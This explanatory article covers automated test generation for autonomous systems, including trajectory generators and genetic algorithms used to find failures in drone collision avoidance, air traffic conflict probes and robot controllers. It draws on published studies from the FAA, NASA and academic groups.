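# Automated trajectory and genetic-algorithm test generation for verifying autonomous systems

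## What is tested, and why the tests are generated by machine

In automated test generation, a program produces the situations in which engineers check how a machine or its software behaves. A test of an autonomous system, such as a self-driving car, drone, mobile robot or spacecraft, usually covers a stretch of time in which the system acts, its surroundings respond, and the system acts again, rather than a single input with a single right answer. Engineers run most generated tests in simulation, where a collision harms nobody.

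Two kinds of test generator appear repeatedly in aviation, spaceflight, robotics and automated driving. Trajectory generators produce timed paths for the aircraft, vehicles or robots in a test. Genetic algorithms vary whole tests over many rounds to find those in which the system performs worst.

### One test from start to finish

The system under test is the autonomous system, or the part of it, whose behaviour the engineers want to check. In *On the Validation of a UAV Collision Avoidance System*, Zou, Alexander and McDermid (2016) built a simulator of encounters between two drones, or unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs). Their system under test was the collision avoidance software, which followed the design of ACAS Xu, the drone version of a family of airborne collision avoidance systems. The source code of ACAS Xu was not public, so Zou et al. wrote their own version from technical reports,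 and they do not guarantee that it performs like the original.

The test begins with an encounter, a period in which two aircraft come within a stated distance of each other. Nine numbers set its starting conditions, including both drones' speeds and the time until they are closest. Zou and colleagues used only encounters in which the drones would collide, or nearly collide, if neither reacted.

Once the simulation starts, each drone broadcasts its position and velocity at every step. The simulator adds noise to what the other drone receives, to imitate the errors of a real radio link and real sensors. The avoidance software reads this noisy data. If it computes a risk of collision, it commands a climb or a descent and sends the other drone a message that rules out a manoeuvre in the same direction. The simulator moves both drones accordingly, adds a random disturbance to represent effects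 such as wind, and passes the new positions back to the software. This repeats until the encounter ends.

Two monitors track the run. A "Proximity Measurer" records the smallest distance between the drones so far, and an "Accident Detector" registers any collision. Zou and colleagues illustrate one head-on encounter in which one drone climbs, the other descends, and they miss each other.

The test oracle is the rule for judging such a record a pass or a fail. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues point out that without an automated oracle, a person has to judge whether the observed behaviour is correct, which limits how much of the rest of testing can be automated. For aircraft the rule is fairly easy to write down. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the usual one,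 which is that two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time. A breach is called a near mid-air collision. The choice of oracle still matters, because two drones that miss each other by 80 feet fail this test but would pass one that counts only collisions.

The simulation also limits what the test can show. A simulation is a program that computes, step by step, how the system and its surroundings would move, and it leaves things out. Zou and colleagues note that a drone flying low might avoid the other aircraft by descending into a mountain. Their simulator would not detect that crash, because it models an infinite sky with no ground.

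A scenario is a tester's description of a situation over time, including the surroundings, the other actors and what they do. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) sets out three levels of detail used in research on automated driving. A functional scenario describes the situation in words, such as "a drone meets another aircraft head-on". A logical scenario gives ranges, such as a speed between 20 and 40 metres per second for the other aircraft. A concrete scenario gives exact values, such as 31 metres per second. Only concrete scenarios can run in a simulator, so a generator creates tests by picking values from the logical scenario's ranges.

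Those ranges should stay within the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to operate. For a car, these include road types, weather and speeds. If a drone's makers rule out flight in strong wind, a crash in a simulated gale is poor evidence of a defect.

Corso and colleagues put the whole loop into symbols, and the notation helps to separate questions that are easy to run together. Write x for the sequence of disturbances over a test (gusts, sensor errors, the other aircraft's turns) and s for the sequence of states that results. With the system and its environment fixed, the simulator is a function f, so that s = f(x). Write ψ for the set of runs that satisfy the safety rule. A tester can then ask for any of the following:

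- some x for which f(x) is not in ψ, that is, any failure at all (the survey's term is falsification);
- the failing x with the highest probability p(x), meaning the most likely way to fail;
- the probability P_fail that f(x) falls outside ψ when x follows the distribution p.

None of these depends on knowing how the system works inside. The tester treats the system as a black box, only feeding in x and observing s. Large neural networks more or less require this approach because they are too big for the methods that prove properties of small ones.

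### Verification and validation

A test might help engineers with verification, which means checking whether a system meets its specification, or with validation, which means checking whether it does its job safely in the real world.

ACAS Xu shows the difference between verification and validation well because nobody writes its rules by hand. Its developers build a probabilistic model of how two aircraft move during an encounter, and attach a penalty or a reward to each outcome. In a simplified example from Zou and colleagues, a collision scores −10,000, a climb or descent scores −100, and staying level scores +50. An optimisation program then computes a table with the best action for every state in the model. Verification checks whether the table is the best one for that model, and it very probably is, since the optimisation methods are old and well proven. Validation checks whether drones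 that follow the table will seldom collide or raise false alarms in actual airspace. A proof about the table cannot settle this, because the answer depends on how well the model matches the airspace.

Authors often use these terms loosely. Corso and colleagues acknowledge that many of the algorithms they survey serve both purposes, and say they chose "validation" to stress the testing of full-scale prototypes in simulated operating conditions. Araujo, Mousavi and Varshosaz, in *Testing, Validation, and Verification of Robotic and Autonomous Systems*, a review of 195 studies, use "testing" to cover all three activities named in their title. Slides from Carnegie Mellon University's *Verification and Validation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) list among their findings that the field still needs "some definitional work". It is safer to check what a study compared the system's behaviour with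 than to rely on its label. Judging a simulated encounter by the 500-foot rule checks a written requirement. It also provides evidence about real flight, but only as far as the simulator resembles real flight.

### Why people, mileage and chance fall short

There are too many possible situations for experts to cover by writing tests by hand, although experts know which situations have caused trouble before and their tests are usually easy to interpret. Trying just ten values for each of the nine numbers that define a drone encounter would produce a billion encounters. Zou and colleagues ran each encounter 100 times, because random disturbances make the outcome vary, and a search of about 100,000 runs took about 300 seconds on their laptop. At that pace, testing all billion encounters would take more than nine years, even with their simulator, which is very simple by current standards.

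The nine numbers also describe only the start. Corso and colleagues stress that a failure is a path through time, so the number of possibilities multiplies with every step. If the wind can push the drone up, down or not at all once a second for 40 seconds, there are 3^40 possible sequences, or about 12 billion billion.

Experts also don't always know which encounters to test. Fewer than 5 in 100 simulated runs of a head-on encounter ended in a collision, although it seems about as dangerous as an encounter between two aircraft can be. The genetic algorithm that Zou and colleagues used found a less obvious danger, in which one drone descends while the other climbs towards it from behind. Between 80 and 90 of 100 runs of such an encounter ended in a collision. The researchers suspect that the drones close so slowly that the software rates the risk as low until they are almost touching, when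 a small disturbance is enough to make them collide. They add that the cause needs further study. They tested their own version of the software, so the result does not show that the official ACAS Xu has the same weakness.

Real-world operation tests a system under real conditions, but it is slow. Zhong and colleagues cite an estimate that a self-driving car would need to drive more than 11 billion miles to show, with 95% confidence, that it is 20% safer than an average human driver. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 500 years to cover that distance. Some situations are also too dangerous to stage, such as a pedestrian stepping out close to the car. Flight tests face the same limits of time, cost and safety, so they can cover only a few situations. These limits are a large part of why developers moved to simulators. By 2021, the robotaxi company Waymo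 had reported more than 15 billion simulated miles.

Testers must choose which situations to simulate. The simplest method is to draw them at random from a stated probability distribution, which engineers call Monte Carlo testing. This is easy to program and is the natural way to estimate P_fail. But mature safety-critical systems fail rarely, and Corso and colleagues observe that random search then becomes inefficient or infeasible. If one run in a million fails, the chance that N random runs all pass is (1 − 0.000001)^N, so a tester needs about three million runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. At a minute per run, a detailed simulator would take more than five years on one machine.

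Monte Carlo testing also needs a trustworthy distribution to sample from. For aircraft, this comes from a statistical encounter model built on radar records. When Zou and colleagues wrote, those records were almost entirely of crewed aircraft, and it was unclear how well they represented encounters between drones. An accident rate computed from the wrong mix of encounters may be inaccurate even if it is very precise.

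### What a generator adds

A generator can help by supplying more realistic material than a tester could write, or by using the results of earlier tests to choose later ones.

A trajectory gives the position of an aircraft, vehicle or robot at each moment. Convincing trajectories are tedious to write by hand because the speeds, turns and climbs all have to fit together. A trajectory generator can produce them in bulk from a model of motion or from recordings of real movement. One method shifts some of the flights in recorded air traffic in time, so that aircraft that passed the same place hours apart now meet. The result can test a collision avoidance system, or the software that warns air traffic controllers of a conflict, an encounter in which aircraft lose their required separation.

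A genetic algorithm keeps a population of tests, scores each by how close the system came to failing, and builds the next generation by recombining and altering the highest-scoring ones. A near miss therefore influences later tests, which it does not do in purely random testing. However, the tests no longer represent ordinary operation. Zou and colleagues state that their method gives no statistical confidence that a system is free of faults, and they see it as a complement to Monte Carlo testing. The two kinds of generator can also be combined, since a genetic algorithm can vary trajectories.

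### Origins in US Navy research

The idea dates back to at least 1993, when Schultz, Grefenstette and De Jong at the US Naval Research Laboratory applied it to the software controller of a simulated autonomous vehicle (*Test and evaluation by genetic algorithms*). Their tests were fault scenarios, which specify what goes wrong with the vehicle while the controller is running it. A genetic algorithm searched for combinations of faults that made the controller do something noteworthy.

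To test the controller, they ran one search for a minimal set of faults that degraded the vehicle's performance and another for a maximal set that the vehicle could tolerate without significant loss of performance. Later work has mostly searched for failures, but the second search shows that a generator can also identify the conditions a system can tolerate.

A year later another Navy group, Davies, McMaster and Stark, had a similar plan for airborne systems with artificial intelligence. *The Use of Genetic Algorithms for Flight Test and Evaluation* discusses the Pilot's Associate, a set of cooperating expert systems (programs that encode specialists' knowledge) meant to advise a pilot in combat. The paper calls its space of possible test cases "practically infinite", and says the same of the F/A-18 fighter's digital flight controls, which were conventional software. It also says that nobody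 had used genetic algorithms for testing before, although its reference list includes a 1992 conference paper by Schultz, Grefenstette and De Jong on adaptive testing of autonomous vehicle controllers.

Their trial was modest and did not involve the Pilot's Associate. The algorithm had to find a good flight path for a hostile interceptor against a friendly escort fighter, and a geometric formula scored each path. Some early paths took the interceptor underground because the formula did not exclude negative altitudes. Penalties and limits on quantities such as speed made the paths more plausible. In a harder version, the best position lay in a narrow cone near the target. The population settled quickly on mediocre solutions and did not find the cone in the time allowed. Davies and colleagues concluded that testers must keep unrealisable tests out of the population from the start, and must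 save the smaller drops in performance that a search for the single worst case would miss. The paper offers little evidence that the method finds faults in AI software, but it describes problems that later researchers also encountered.

The size of the test space still troubles practitioners. For *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) worked with 21 practitioners at a car maker, who listed 12 open questions about testing automated driving, including how to handle an "infinite state space of test scenarios". The practitioners gave that question an average rating of 3.2 on a five-point scale. They gave an average of 4.4 to two questions about end-to-end systems, in which a learned model replaces the separate modules for perception, planning and control. The first was how such a design changes the testing, and the second was how to argue that the testing is complete.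 The researchers found 16 relevant studies on testing these systems, all mainly about generating critical scenarios, some of them with genetic algorithms, but they found only one study on completeness.

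## Generating trajectories as test data

Test trajectories should resemble how real aircraft or robots move and produce the situation the tester wants to study. These aims often conflict because the situations worth studying are rare in ordinary operation. Recordings of real flights are the most realistic test data, but the tester has little control over what happens in them. A path computed from equations can take almost any shape, but it is only as realistic as the equations.

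### Moving recorded flights in time

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had difficulty getting test data for conflict probes, programs that warn air traffic controllers of a conflict some minutes before it would happen. In 1996 it set up a team to measure how accurate the warnings were. The accuracy test for one probe required traffic that was based on real recordings and included a minimum number of conflicts. But as Oaks and Paglione point out in *Generation of Realistic Air Traffic Scenarios Using a Genetic Algorithm*, recordings of normal operation contain no conflicts, because controllers prevent them. The recordings do contain looser encounters, which the team defined as two aircraft passing within 25 nautical miles horizontally and 5,000 feet vertically. At cruising altitudes, a conflict meant that two aircraft were less than 5 miles apart horizontally and, depending on the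 altitude, less than 1,000 or 2,000 feet apart vertically.

The team's solution was time shifting, which adds a fixed amount of time to everything in a flight's recording, including the flight plan, the controllers' clearances and every position. The aircraft then follows its real path at its real speeds, only earlier or later.

Suppose two aircraft fly level at the same altitude, both at v = 8 nautical miles a minute (480 knots). Their paths cross at right angles, and the second aircraft reaches the crossing g minutes after the first. When the first aircraft is t minutes past the crossing, it is vt miles beyond it and the second is v(g − t) miles short of it. Their distance is therefore

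d(t) = v √(t² + (g − t)²).

The distance between the aircraft is smallest at t = g/2, when it equals vg/√2. Engineers call both this moment and this distance the closest point of approach. If the aircraft cross 10 minutes apart, they never come closer than about 57 miles. If a shift of 9.5 minutes cuts the gap to half a minute, they pass 2.8 miles apart, which is a conflict. Any gap shorter than about 53 seconds would also produce a conflict.

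The team first chose its shifts in two simple ways. In time compression, the shift is a constant multiplied by the time between an early reference time and the start of the flight. With a constant of −0.5, a flight that began 60 minutes after the reference time begins 30 minutes after it. The denser traffic creates conflicts, but at that setting about twice as many aircraft are in the air at once, possibly more than controllers would accept.

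The other method was to draw each flight's shift at random. In the crossing example, if the gap could fall anywhere within an hour around zero, about 3 draws in 100 would produce a conflict. That is enough when a recording contains many crossing paths. Both methods satisfied the accuracy test, but neither controlled what kind of conflicts it produced.

Random time shifts produce more conflicts at large crossing angles than at small ones. If two aircraft fly at the same speed v, their headings differ by an angle θ, and they reach the crossing point g seconds apart, the smallest distance between them is vg cos(θ/2). At 30 degrees, they conflict only if the gap is under 39 seconds, but at 150 degrees they conflict if it is under 145 seconds. Random shifts therefore turn a nearly head-on crossing into a conflict almost four times as often as a shallow one. Different angles also test different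 abilities. Predictions for two aircraft on nearly the same track are very sensitive to errors in speed, while head-on aircraft close so fast that there is little time to react. An accuracy score averaged over randomly generated conflicts therefore depends partly on how many occur at each angle.

The shifts cannot be set one pair of flights at a time, because moving one flight changes its timing against all the others. A recording of 500 flights has 124,750 pairs but only 500 shifts to adjust. Oaks and Paglione therefore had a genetic algorithm pick the shifts. Each candidate solution contains one shift for each flight. The tester specifies how the conflicts should be distributed by horizontal and vertical distance at the closest point, by encounter angle (the angle between the two headings), and by whether the aircraft are level, climbing or descending. A candidate scores better the closer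 its conflicts come to these target distributions.

Unlike the search that found the dangerous drone encounters described earlier, this one looks for test data that meet a specification, and it does not involve the conflict probe. It may never produce the traffic that is most difficult for the probe, but testers can use the same traffic to compare different probes fairly, or the same probe before and after a change. Paglione, Oaks and Ryan argue in *Methodology for Evaluating and Regression Testing a Conflict Probe* that a probe's accuracy needs to be reassessed whenever its software changes, if controllers are to keep their confidence in it. Traffic tuned to the weaknesses of one version would be poorly suited to that reassessment.

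Petzinger, Oaks and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluation of a genetic algorithm that modifies air traffic data*, report that the search took dramatically longer to reach an acceptable solution as the FAA required larger recordings and more constraints. They spread the work over several computers in an "Island Model", in which each computer runs its own population and the populations occasionally exchange information. They measured the quality of the resulting traffic as well as the time, because a faster search is useful only if the traffic still matches the target distributions.

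A year later the FAA had rewritten the program in Java. Petzinger, Oaks and Nelson (2012) report in *Jaguar* that the new version ran faster because it divided the scoring among several processors and stored scores to avoid recomputing them, and that it found better solutions because it calculated conflicts more accurately. That calculation matters as much as the search, because an algorithm that miscounts conflicts can appear to match the target perfectly and still produce the wrong traffic.

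Ritchie, Fabian and colleagues, who also worked on conflict generation with the FAA, note in *EnAcT* that time shifting can only use flights that somebody has flown. Even with a better search, a tester cannot ask for a particular conflict, such as two given aircraft types meeting at 90 degrees over a given place. They add that the FAA had tried the method only on en route traffic, meaning aircraft between airports, and would need to evaluate it separately for traffic near airports.

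Recorded paths also contain turns and climbs that controllers used to keep aircraft apart. After a time shift, an aircraft may turn to avoid traffic that is no longer there, then fly straight at an aircraft it now meets. This is tolerable for testing a conflict probe, because each aircraft only needs to have a position at each moment, but it would be a poor test of how two aircraft respond to each other. Julião (2022), in a thesis at Delft University of Technology, uses time shifting to reduce the bias that controllers' actions leave in recorded traffic.

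Testers can also select flights instead of moving them. Chatterji and Zheng's *Automated Scenario Generation for Meeting Human-in-the-Loop Simulation Requirements* describes a NASA process for simulations in which people take part. The process generates a traffic scenario, then filters the flights by properties such as route length, cruising speed, altitude and time of entry. Filtering can make traffic suit an experiment, but it cannot make two aircraft meet if they don't meet in the original traffic.

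### Drawing encounters from a statistical model

A statistical encounter model uses probabilities in place of individual recordings. Its developers estimate from a large body of radar tracks how often aircraft show particular speeds, altitudes, climb rates and turns, and which of these tend to occur together. A program then creates a new encounter by drawing values from those probabilities. The resulting paths should look plausible even if no aircraft has ever flown them.

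MIT Lincoln Laboratory published two such models of American airspace in 2008. The correlated model links the behaviour of the two aircraft, as happens when a controller is directing them, while the uncorrelated model lets them move independently. Testers can sample as many encounters as they want from a model. Common situations appear often in the samples and unusual ones seldom, which estimates of accident rates depend on.

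Ritchie and colleagues object that the Lincoln Laboratory model they examined generates all its encounters at random, so a tester cannot specify which kind to produce. They also say it covers only en route airspace, where aircraft seldom change altitude. The laboratory was working on a new model when they wrote.

Those limits help explain why a model of crewed traffic may suit drones badly, a doubt that Zou and colleagues had already raised about the radar records. A fitted model has little basis for producing behaviour that is rare in its data. Airliners in cruise mostly fly straight, whereas Ritchie and colleagues expect drones to be more likely to turn during a conflict. A small quadcopter can also stop in mid-air or fly backwards. Tests drawn from airliner statistics may never expose a drone's avoidance software to the movements that nearby aircraft make in real flight.

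Conflicts are also hard to count because controllers prevent them. Ritchie and colleagues estimated what would have happened without the controllers, using 24 hours of flight data from all 20 US en route control centres for 31 January 2016, a busy winter day with few delays. For each pair of flights, an FAA program called the Trajectory Conflict Probe predicted where both aircraft were heading from each recorded position. It logged a hypothetical conflict if it kept predicting that the aircraft would come too close. The conflict stayed in the log even if a controller then changed one aircraft's route and the prediction disappeared.

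The researchers used these events to build a distribution for each property of a conflict. They grouped the locations in each centre's airspace into 20 clusters, then sorted the horizontal distances into one-mile bins and the vertical distances into 500-foot bins. In the Denver centre's airspace, most of the hypothetical conflicts were between aircraft on crossing paths, and very few were head-on. Both aircraft were usually in level flight. The events involved 66 types of aircraft.

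This is an inventive source of statistics, but if the Trajectory Conflict Probe tends to miss a certain kind of conflict, that kind will be rare in the distributions and in tests drawn from them. The recordings also come from a day chosen for its lack of delays, so they are a poor guide to traffic avoiding thunderstorms. Ritchie and colleagues planned to add recordings from the rest of the year. Each distribution describes only one property, so a program that draws each property separately could place a slow propeller aircraft at a jet's cruising altitude.

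### Working backwards from the closest point

Ritchie and colleagues collected these statistics as input for EnAcT ("Encounters from Actual Trajectories"), which produces synthetic paths despite its name. It helps test detect-and-avoid systems, which look out for other aircraft when there is no pilot on board to do so. The user specifies the encounter at the closest point of approach, and the program computes two trajectories that lead there.

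The user gives the position and heading of one aircraft, the ownship, at that moment. The user also sets the horizontal distance H₀ and vertical distance V₀ to the other aircraft, the intruder, as well as the encounter angle and both aircraft types. Speeds and climb rates come from the Base of Aircraft Data (BADA), a set of performance tables from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. To generate many tests, the user can supply probability distributions instead of single values.

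What remains unknown is where to put the intruder. It must lie somewhere on a circle of radius H₀ around the ownship, but at most points on that circle the two aircraft would be even closer a moment earlier or later. The specified moment would then not be the closest point. To rule this out, the rate of change of the squared distance must be zero at that moment:

H₀ · dH/dt + V₀ · dV/dt = 0.

Here H and V are the horizontal and vertical distances over time. The only unknown in the equation is the bearing from the ownship to the intruder, which EnAcT finds numerically. If one aircraft is flying north and the other east, both level and at the same speed, the solutions are close to 45 degrees, where the intruder passes in front of the ownship, and 225 degrees, where it passes behind. Once the program has the bearing, it builds both paths on a spherical Earth. If no bearing satisfies the conditions,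 it records this and moves to the next request.

The researchers compared the closest points of 100,000 generated trajectories with the values they had requested. The average error in horizontal distance was less than a trillionth of a foot, which is rounding error. They also inspected a few encounters visually. These checks show that the program solves its equation correctly, but they don't test whether real aircraft fly this way, because they compare the output with the program's own inputs. The trajectories may be unrealistic, since each aircraft keeps a constant speed and climb rate and never turns. The researchers list turns as future work, although they intend the program for drones, which they consider especially likely to turn.

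EnAcT thus suits tests of whether a system recognises a given geometry. Testing how a system copes with an intruder that changes course halfway requires a generator that models manoeuvres.

### Flying a plan or a procedure

Real aircraft turn and change speed to follow a route or procedure, and a generator can imitate this. Hill, Patterson and Gregory's *Simple Pattern Traffic Generation for Automated Flight Research in Non-Towered Traffic Patterns* describes a NASA tool, Simple Pattern Traffic, for small airports without a control tower, where pilots organise themselves by flying a rectangular pattern around the runway. The tool generates the other aircraft in tests of software that must predict this traffic and replan its own landing around it.

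The program first builds a flight plan outwards from the runway, as a series of waypoints with target speeds. The user chooses the aircraft type and how it joins the pattern, and can add common complications such as a late turn or an abandoned landing. Random offsets keep the flights from being identical. They can reach 150% of the pattern's width at the starting point but shrink to 5% on the final approach, much as real flights converge on the runway. The program then simulates the flight in small time steps. It models turns as circular arcs and makes a correction whenever the aircraft drifts too far to reach the next waypoint.

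The tool simulates each aircraft independently of the others. It creates or removes spacing problems by changing the start time of a finished flight, so time shifting works on synthetic traffic as well. It does not check whether a request is feasible, and Hill and colleagues warn that a user could request a landing on a 2,300-foot strip by an airliner the size of a Boeing 737.

Their evidence that the flights are realistic is fairly thin. They plot batches of ten flights and a map of 560 flight plans and judge that the spread matches what one would expect of real approaches, but they make no numerical comparison with recorded flights. They also deliberately keep the flights close to textbook patterns so that researchers can refine their algorithms on unambiguous examples. This is sensible early in development, but success against such traffic is weak evidence that an algorithm will work at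 an airfield where a pilot cuts a corner of the pattern and forgets to announce it.

NASA's Multimodal Adaptable Trajectory Generator (MATG) covers a wider range of aircraft, and its developers tested it more thoroughly. Abramson and Sahlman (2025), in *Flight Modeling and Trajectory Prediction for Diverse Applications*, wanted one generator for airliners, drones and electric air taxis. BADA lacks adequate data for the air taxis, so users can supply their own limits on bank angle, acceleration and climb. At each time step Δt, MATG advances the position by simple extrapolation:

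x(t + Δt) = x(t) + u sin θ Δt

y(t + Δt) = y(t) + u cos θ Δt

z(t + Δt) = z(t) + v Δt

Here x points east, y north and z up, u is the speed over the ground, θ is the course measured from north, and v is the vertical speed. If u, θ and v stay constant, these equations give a straight line. The program curves the path towards the next waypoint by updating course and speed within the aircraft's limits. The rate of turn is g tan φ / u, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and φ is the bank angle. At a bank of 15 degrees, a 90-degree turn takes about 37 seconds at 120 knots and about 22 seconds at 70 knots. A user may therefore want to add a rule such as "slow to 70 knots before sharp turns", which MATG accepts alongside the flight plan.

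Abramson and Sahlman made speed a priority because a simulation of avoidance software may need thousands of trial paths. MATG computes a typical air taxi flight in about half a millisecond. They also required that it never fail, whatever the input. If waypoints are too close together for the aircraft's speed, the program skips those the aircraft cannot reach, and if the aircraft arrives too high to land, it turns back for another attempt. This keeps a long simulation running, but the flight may no longer be the one the tester planned, so the tester has to check the list of reached waypoints that the program returns.

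They compared MATG's paths with radar tracks of real flights under visual flight rules and with paths from two other simulators, one of which (Fe3) was run with two different aircraft models. The table gives distances in nautical miles, averaged over the flights.

| Compared with | Flights | Mean distance apart | Largest distance apart | Mean time difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fe3 simulator, simpler model | 8 | 0.42 | 1.06 | 24 seconds |
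| Fe3 simulator, detailed model | 8 | 0.54 | 1.01 | 4 seconds |
| Airspace Traffic Generator | 11 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 7 seconds |
| Radar tracks of real flights | 6 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 4 seconds |

Only the last row compares MATG with real flights. Nobody had the pilots' plans for the six flights, so another program inferred the waypoints, speeds and bank angles from the radar tracks. MATG then had to reproduce the tracks from a summary of those same tracks. The result supports the researchers' conclusion that MATG generates realistic paths if it receives accurate plans and performance data, but it doesn't show how a tester could invent a realistic plan.

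Whether 0.26 miles is good enough depends on the test. It is small compared with the 5-mile separation standard for en route traffic, but it is also about 1,580 feet, more than three times the horizontal limit of 500 feet for a near mid-air collision. MATG could therefore generate plausible traffic, but if someone used it to reconstruct a real near miss, the simulated aircraft might pass well clear of each other or collide.

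### Building a conflict on the software's own answer

Some situations arise only after the system under test has acted. AutoResolver, developed at NASA's Ames Research Center, proposes route changes to resolve conflicts between aircraft. A proposed route may take an aircraft out of one conflict and into another, called a secondary conflict. A tester cannot set up a secondary conflict in advance without knowing which route AutoResolver will choose.

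Dimjašević and Giannakopoulou (2015), in *Test-Case Generation for Runtime Analysis and Vice-Versa*, tested AutoResolver through a wrapper, a layer of code around it that left its 65,000 lines unchanged. The wrapper replaces the much larger software environment that normally supplies trajectories. Testers enter a few numbers, such as airspeed, initial heading, climb rate and change of heading, and the wrapper generates conflicting flights from them. To create a secondary conflict, it first has AutoResolver resolve a conflict between two aircraft, then places a third aircraft on the new route.

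The researchers generated 3.5 million test cases with about five conflicts each. They ran each case at nine moments, advancing all the aircraft by one minute before each new call to AutoResolver, which effectively made 31.5 million tests. These repeated runs showed how the software's choice of manoeuvre changed as a conflict got closer. In one case, it proposed the same type of manoeuvre when the loss of separation was between 430 and 190 seconds away, switched to another type at 130 and 70 seconds, and offered none at 10. In another, a conflict 445 seconds away was absent when the wrapper called AutoResolver again one and two minutes later, then reappeared, and the researchers put a question mark beside the gap.

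The wrapper also checked four requirements during the runs, and the results show how carefully one has to read a large number of passes:

- The requirement that every conflict should receive a resolution failed, but this was no bug. AutoResolver deliberately leaves some conflicts alone, including those less than one minute or more than eight minutes away.
- AutoResolver always handled the initial conflicts in order of urgency, as it should.
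- The tests found no violation of the rule for ordering new conflicts, but none of the 3.5 million cases had exercised the relevant code. It needed conflicts with weather, which the wrapper could not yet produce.
- Several tests appeared to show AutoResolver choosing a route that caused a more urgent conflict. The fault was in the wrapper.

The researchers found the third result only because they had added a second set of monitors, which checked whether the tests exercised each requirement at all. Without these monitors, the rule for new conflicts would have looked as well tested as the rule for initial ones. The fourth result shows that bugs in a trajectory generator can look like failures of the system under test.

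### Paths that a drone can fly, but only just

In aviation tests, the generated trajectories are usually those of the other traffic. In tests of a drone or mobile robot, the tester may instead give the machine a path to follow and measure how far it strays. The test reveals little if the path is easy, and nothing if the path is impossible, because every controller fails. In 2020 Hildebrandt and colleagues built a generator for paths that are feasible but stressful for the robot.

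*Tool Pipeline*, the instructions for their software, describes a program that scatters waypoints through a space (250 in the example) and builds a path from one to the next. The most detailed setting uses a model of the drone's motion. From the current state, the program tries combinations of control inputs spread over their allowed range, computes where each would take the drone, and accepts only waypoints the drone could reach. Trying every path would take too long, so the program uses beam search, which keeps only a few partial paths at each step and extends those. A simpler setting replaces the motion model with a maximum speed, and the simplest uses no model.

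The motion model ensures that a path is feasible, while a separate score favours paths that are hard to follow. Testers can choose a hand-written score or have the program learn one. To learn a score, testers fly a first batch of paths, measure the drone's performance, and fit a regression model that predicts performance from the features of a path. The program uses these predictions to choose the next batch. Each type of flight controller gets its own regression model, since a path that is hard for one may be easy for another.

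A one-minute demonstration illustrates the benefit of modelling the drone's motion. With the full model, the program examined 11,561 partial and complete paths and finished five, all of them valid. Without a model, it spent more of the minute searching, examined almost 4.9 million paths and finished 105, none of them valid. This was a single run, whereas the study itself allowed two hours. "Valid" also means only that a path satisfies the motion model. If the model exaggerates what the drone can do, the stress tests will be impossible to fly, and if it is too cautious, they will be too gentle. The obvious remedy is to fly some of the paths, and the pipeline has provisions for a commercial drone, the Parrot Anafi, in simulation and outdoors.

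### Starting from a flight that happened

Test generation can also start from a drone's flight log. Khatiri, Panichella and Tonella take this approach in *Simulation-based Test Case Generation for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* to keep simulated tests close to situations from the field. Their program, which they later renamed SURREALIST, recreates a logged flight in a simulator, then gradually alters the surroundings until the flight becomes dangerous.

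Replaying the logged commands is not enough to reproduce a flight, because the real and simulated drones differ in weight, motor power and sensors, and the wind differs too. For a drone that flies itself around obstacles, the log may not record what those obstacles were. The program therefore searches for an obstacle that makes the simulated drone fly the logged path. It moves, resizes or rotates a box, reruns the flight, and keeps each change that brings the two paths closer. This search is greedy because it always builds on the best test so far, whereas a genetic algorithm keeps a population of tests. It adjusts one property at a time, doubling the step size after repeated successes and halving it when neither direction helps.

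The program compares paths using dynamic time warping, which pairs the points of two paths in order, allowing one flight to run ahead of or behind the other, and adds up the distances between the pairs. Khatiri and colleagues tried the method on a real flight around a shipping container in an empty car park. They ran the search ten times from each of two initial boxes. The average warping distance fell from 383.5 to 63.2 with the first box and from 116.1 to 59.1 with the second. The largest gap between the matched paths ended at slightly over one metre for both boxes.

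Those figures need to be judged against how much the simulator varies from run to run. Simulated flights with identical settings were an average distance of 58.5 apart. The reconstruction was thus about as close to the real flight as repeated simulations are to each other, and a longer search could hardly have improved it. However, the searches did not all find the same box. Different obstacles can lead to the same path, so matching the flight does not prove that the program has recovered the scene.

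For the second stage, the researchers used a flight past a small building and added a second obstacle that the program could move. The program searched for positions that brought the drone close to the obstacles. In the original layout, the drone kept about 3.4 metres away. In all ten searches, the program found a layout in which the drone sometimes crashed. On average, the drone hit an obstacle in 25% of the simulations of the final layout and came within 1.5 metres of one in 84%, including the crashes. Each search ran about 37 evaluations of ten simulations each and took roughly four hours.

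When the obstacles stood closer together, the drone consistently went around them and stayed safe. With a somewhat wider gap, its route varied from run to run, and some of those routes ended in a collision. A tester who focused on the most cramped layouts would have missed these collisions.

Khatiri and colleagues reproduced a real flight around the container, but the flight that their program turned into a crash was simulated from the start. They did not take any single logged flight through both steps, and they did not fly any of the dangerous layouts with a real drone. They also used only one autopilot (the open-source PX4) and one simulator (Gazebo), and say that they cannot claim the results carry over to others.

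## Encoding tests and running a genetic algorithm

A greedy search like the one Khatiri and colleagues used can get stuck at an obstacle layout that no single change makes harder for the drone, even if a very different layout would be harder. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of tests, so it can also combine parts of two tests into a new one. To do this, it needs an encoding, which is a list of numbers or choices that represents one test.

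### The procedure in order

Searches of this kind differ in their details but share one cycle:

1. Encode the test. The tester decides which numbers describe a test and what range each number may take.
2. Create a population. The program fills a set of these lists, usually at random within the ranges.
3. Simulate. It turns each list into a concrete scenario and runs it.
4. Score. A fitness function converts the record of the run into a number, which is higher the closer the test came to a collision or whatever else the tester is looking for.
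5. Select parents. The program picks tests to build on, favouring those with high scores.
6. Cross over. It exchanges parts between two parents to make new lists.
7. Mutate. It alters some of the new lists at random.
8. Repeat. The new lists form the next generation, and the program returns to step 3.
9. Stop. The search ends when the time or the number of simulations runs out, or when a test reaches a target score.

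Selection works the same way whether the lists describe aircraft or roads. Testers use their knowledge of the subject mainly to design the encoding, the simulator and the fitness function, although some also write crossover and mutation rules specific to one kind of test.

Simulation usually takes most of the search time. Humeniuk and Khomh (2025), in *Representation Improvement in Latent Space for Search-Based Testing of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, search for obstacle layouts that make a simulated drone fail and roads that make a simulated car fail. One drone test takes four to five minutes, so their budget of 200 simulations takes 13 to 17 hours if the tests run one after another. Testers therefore want to use as much information as possible from each generation to create the next.

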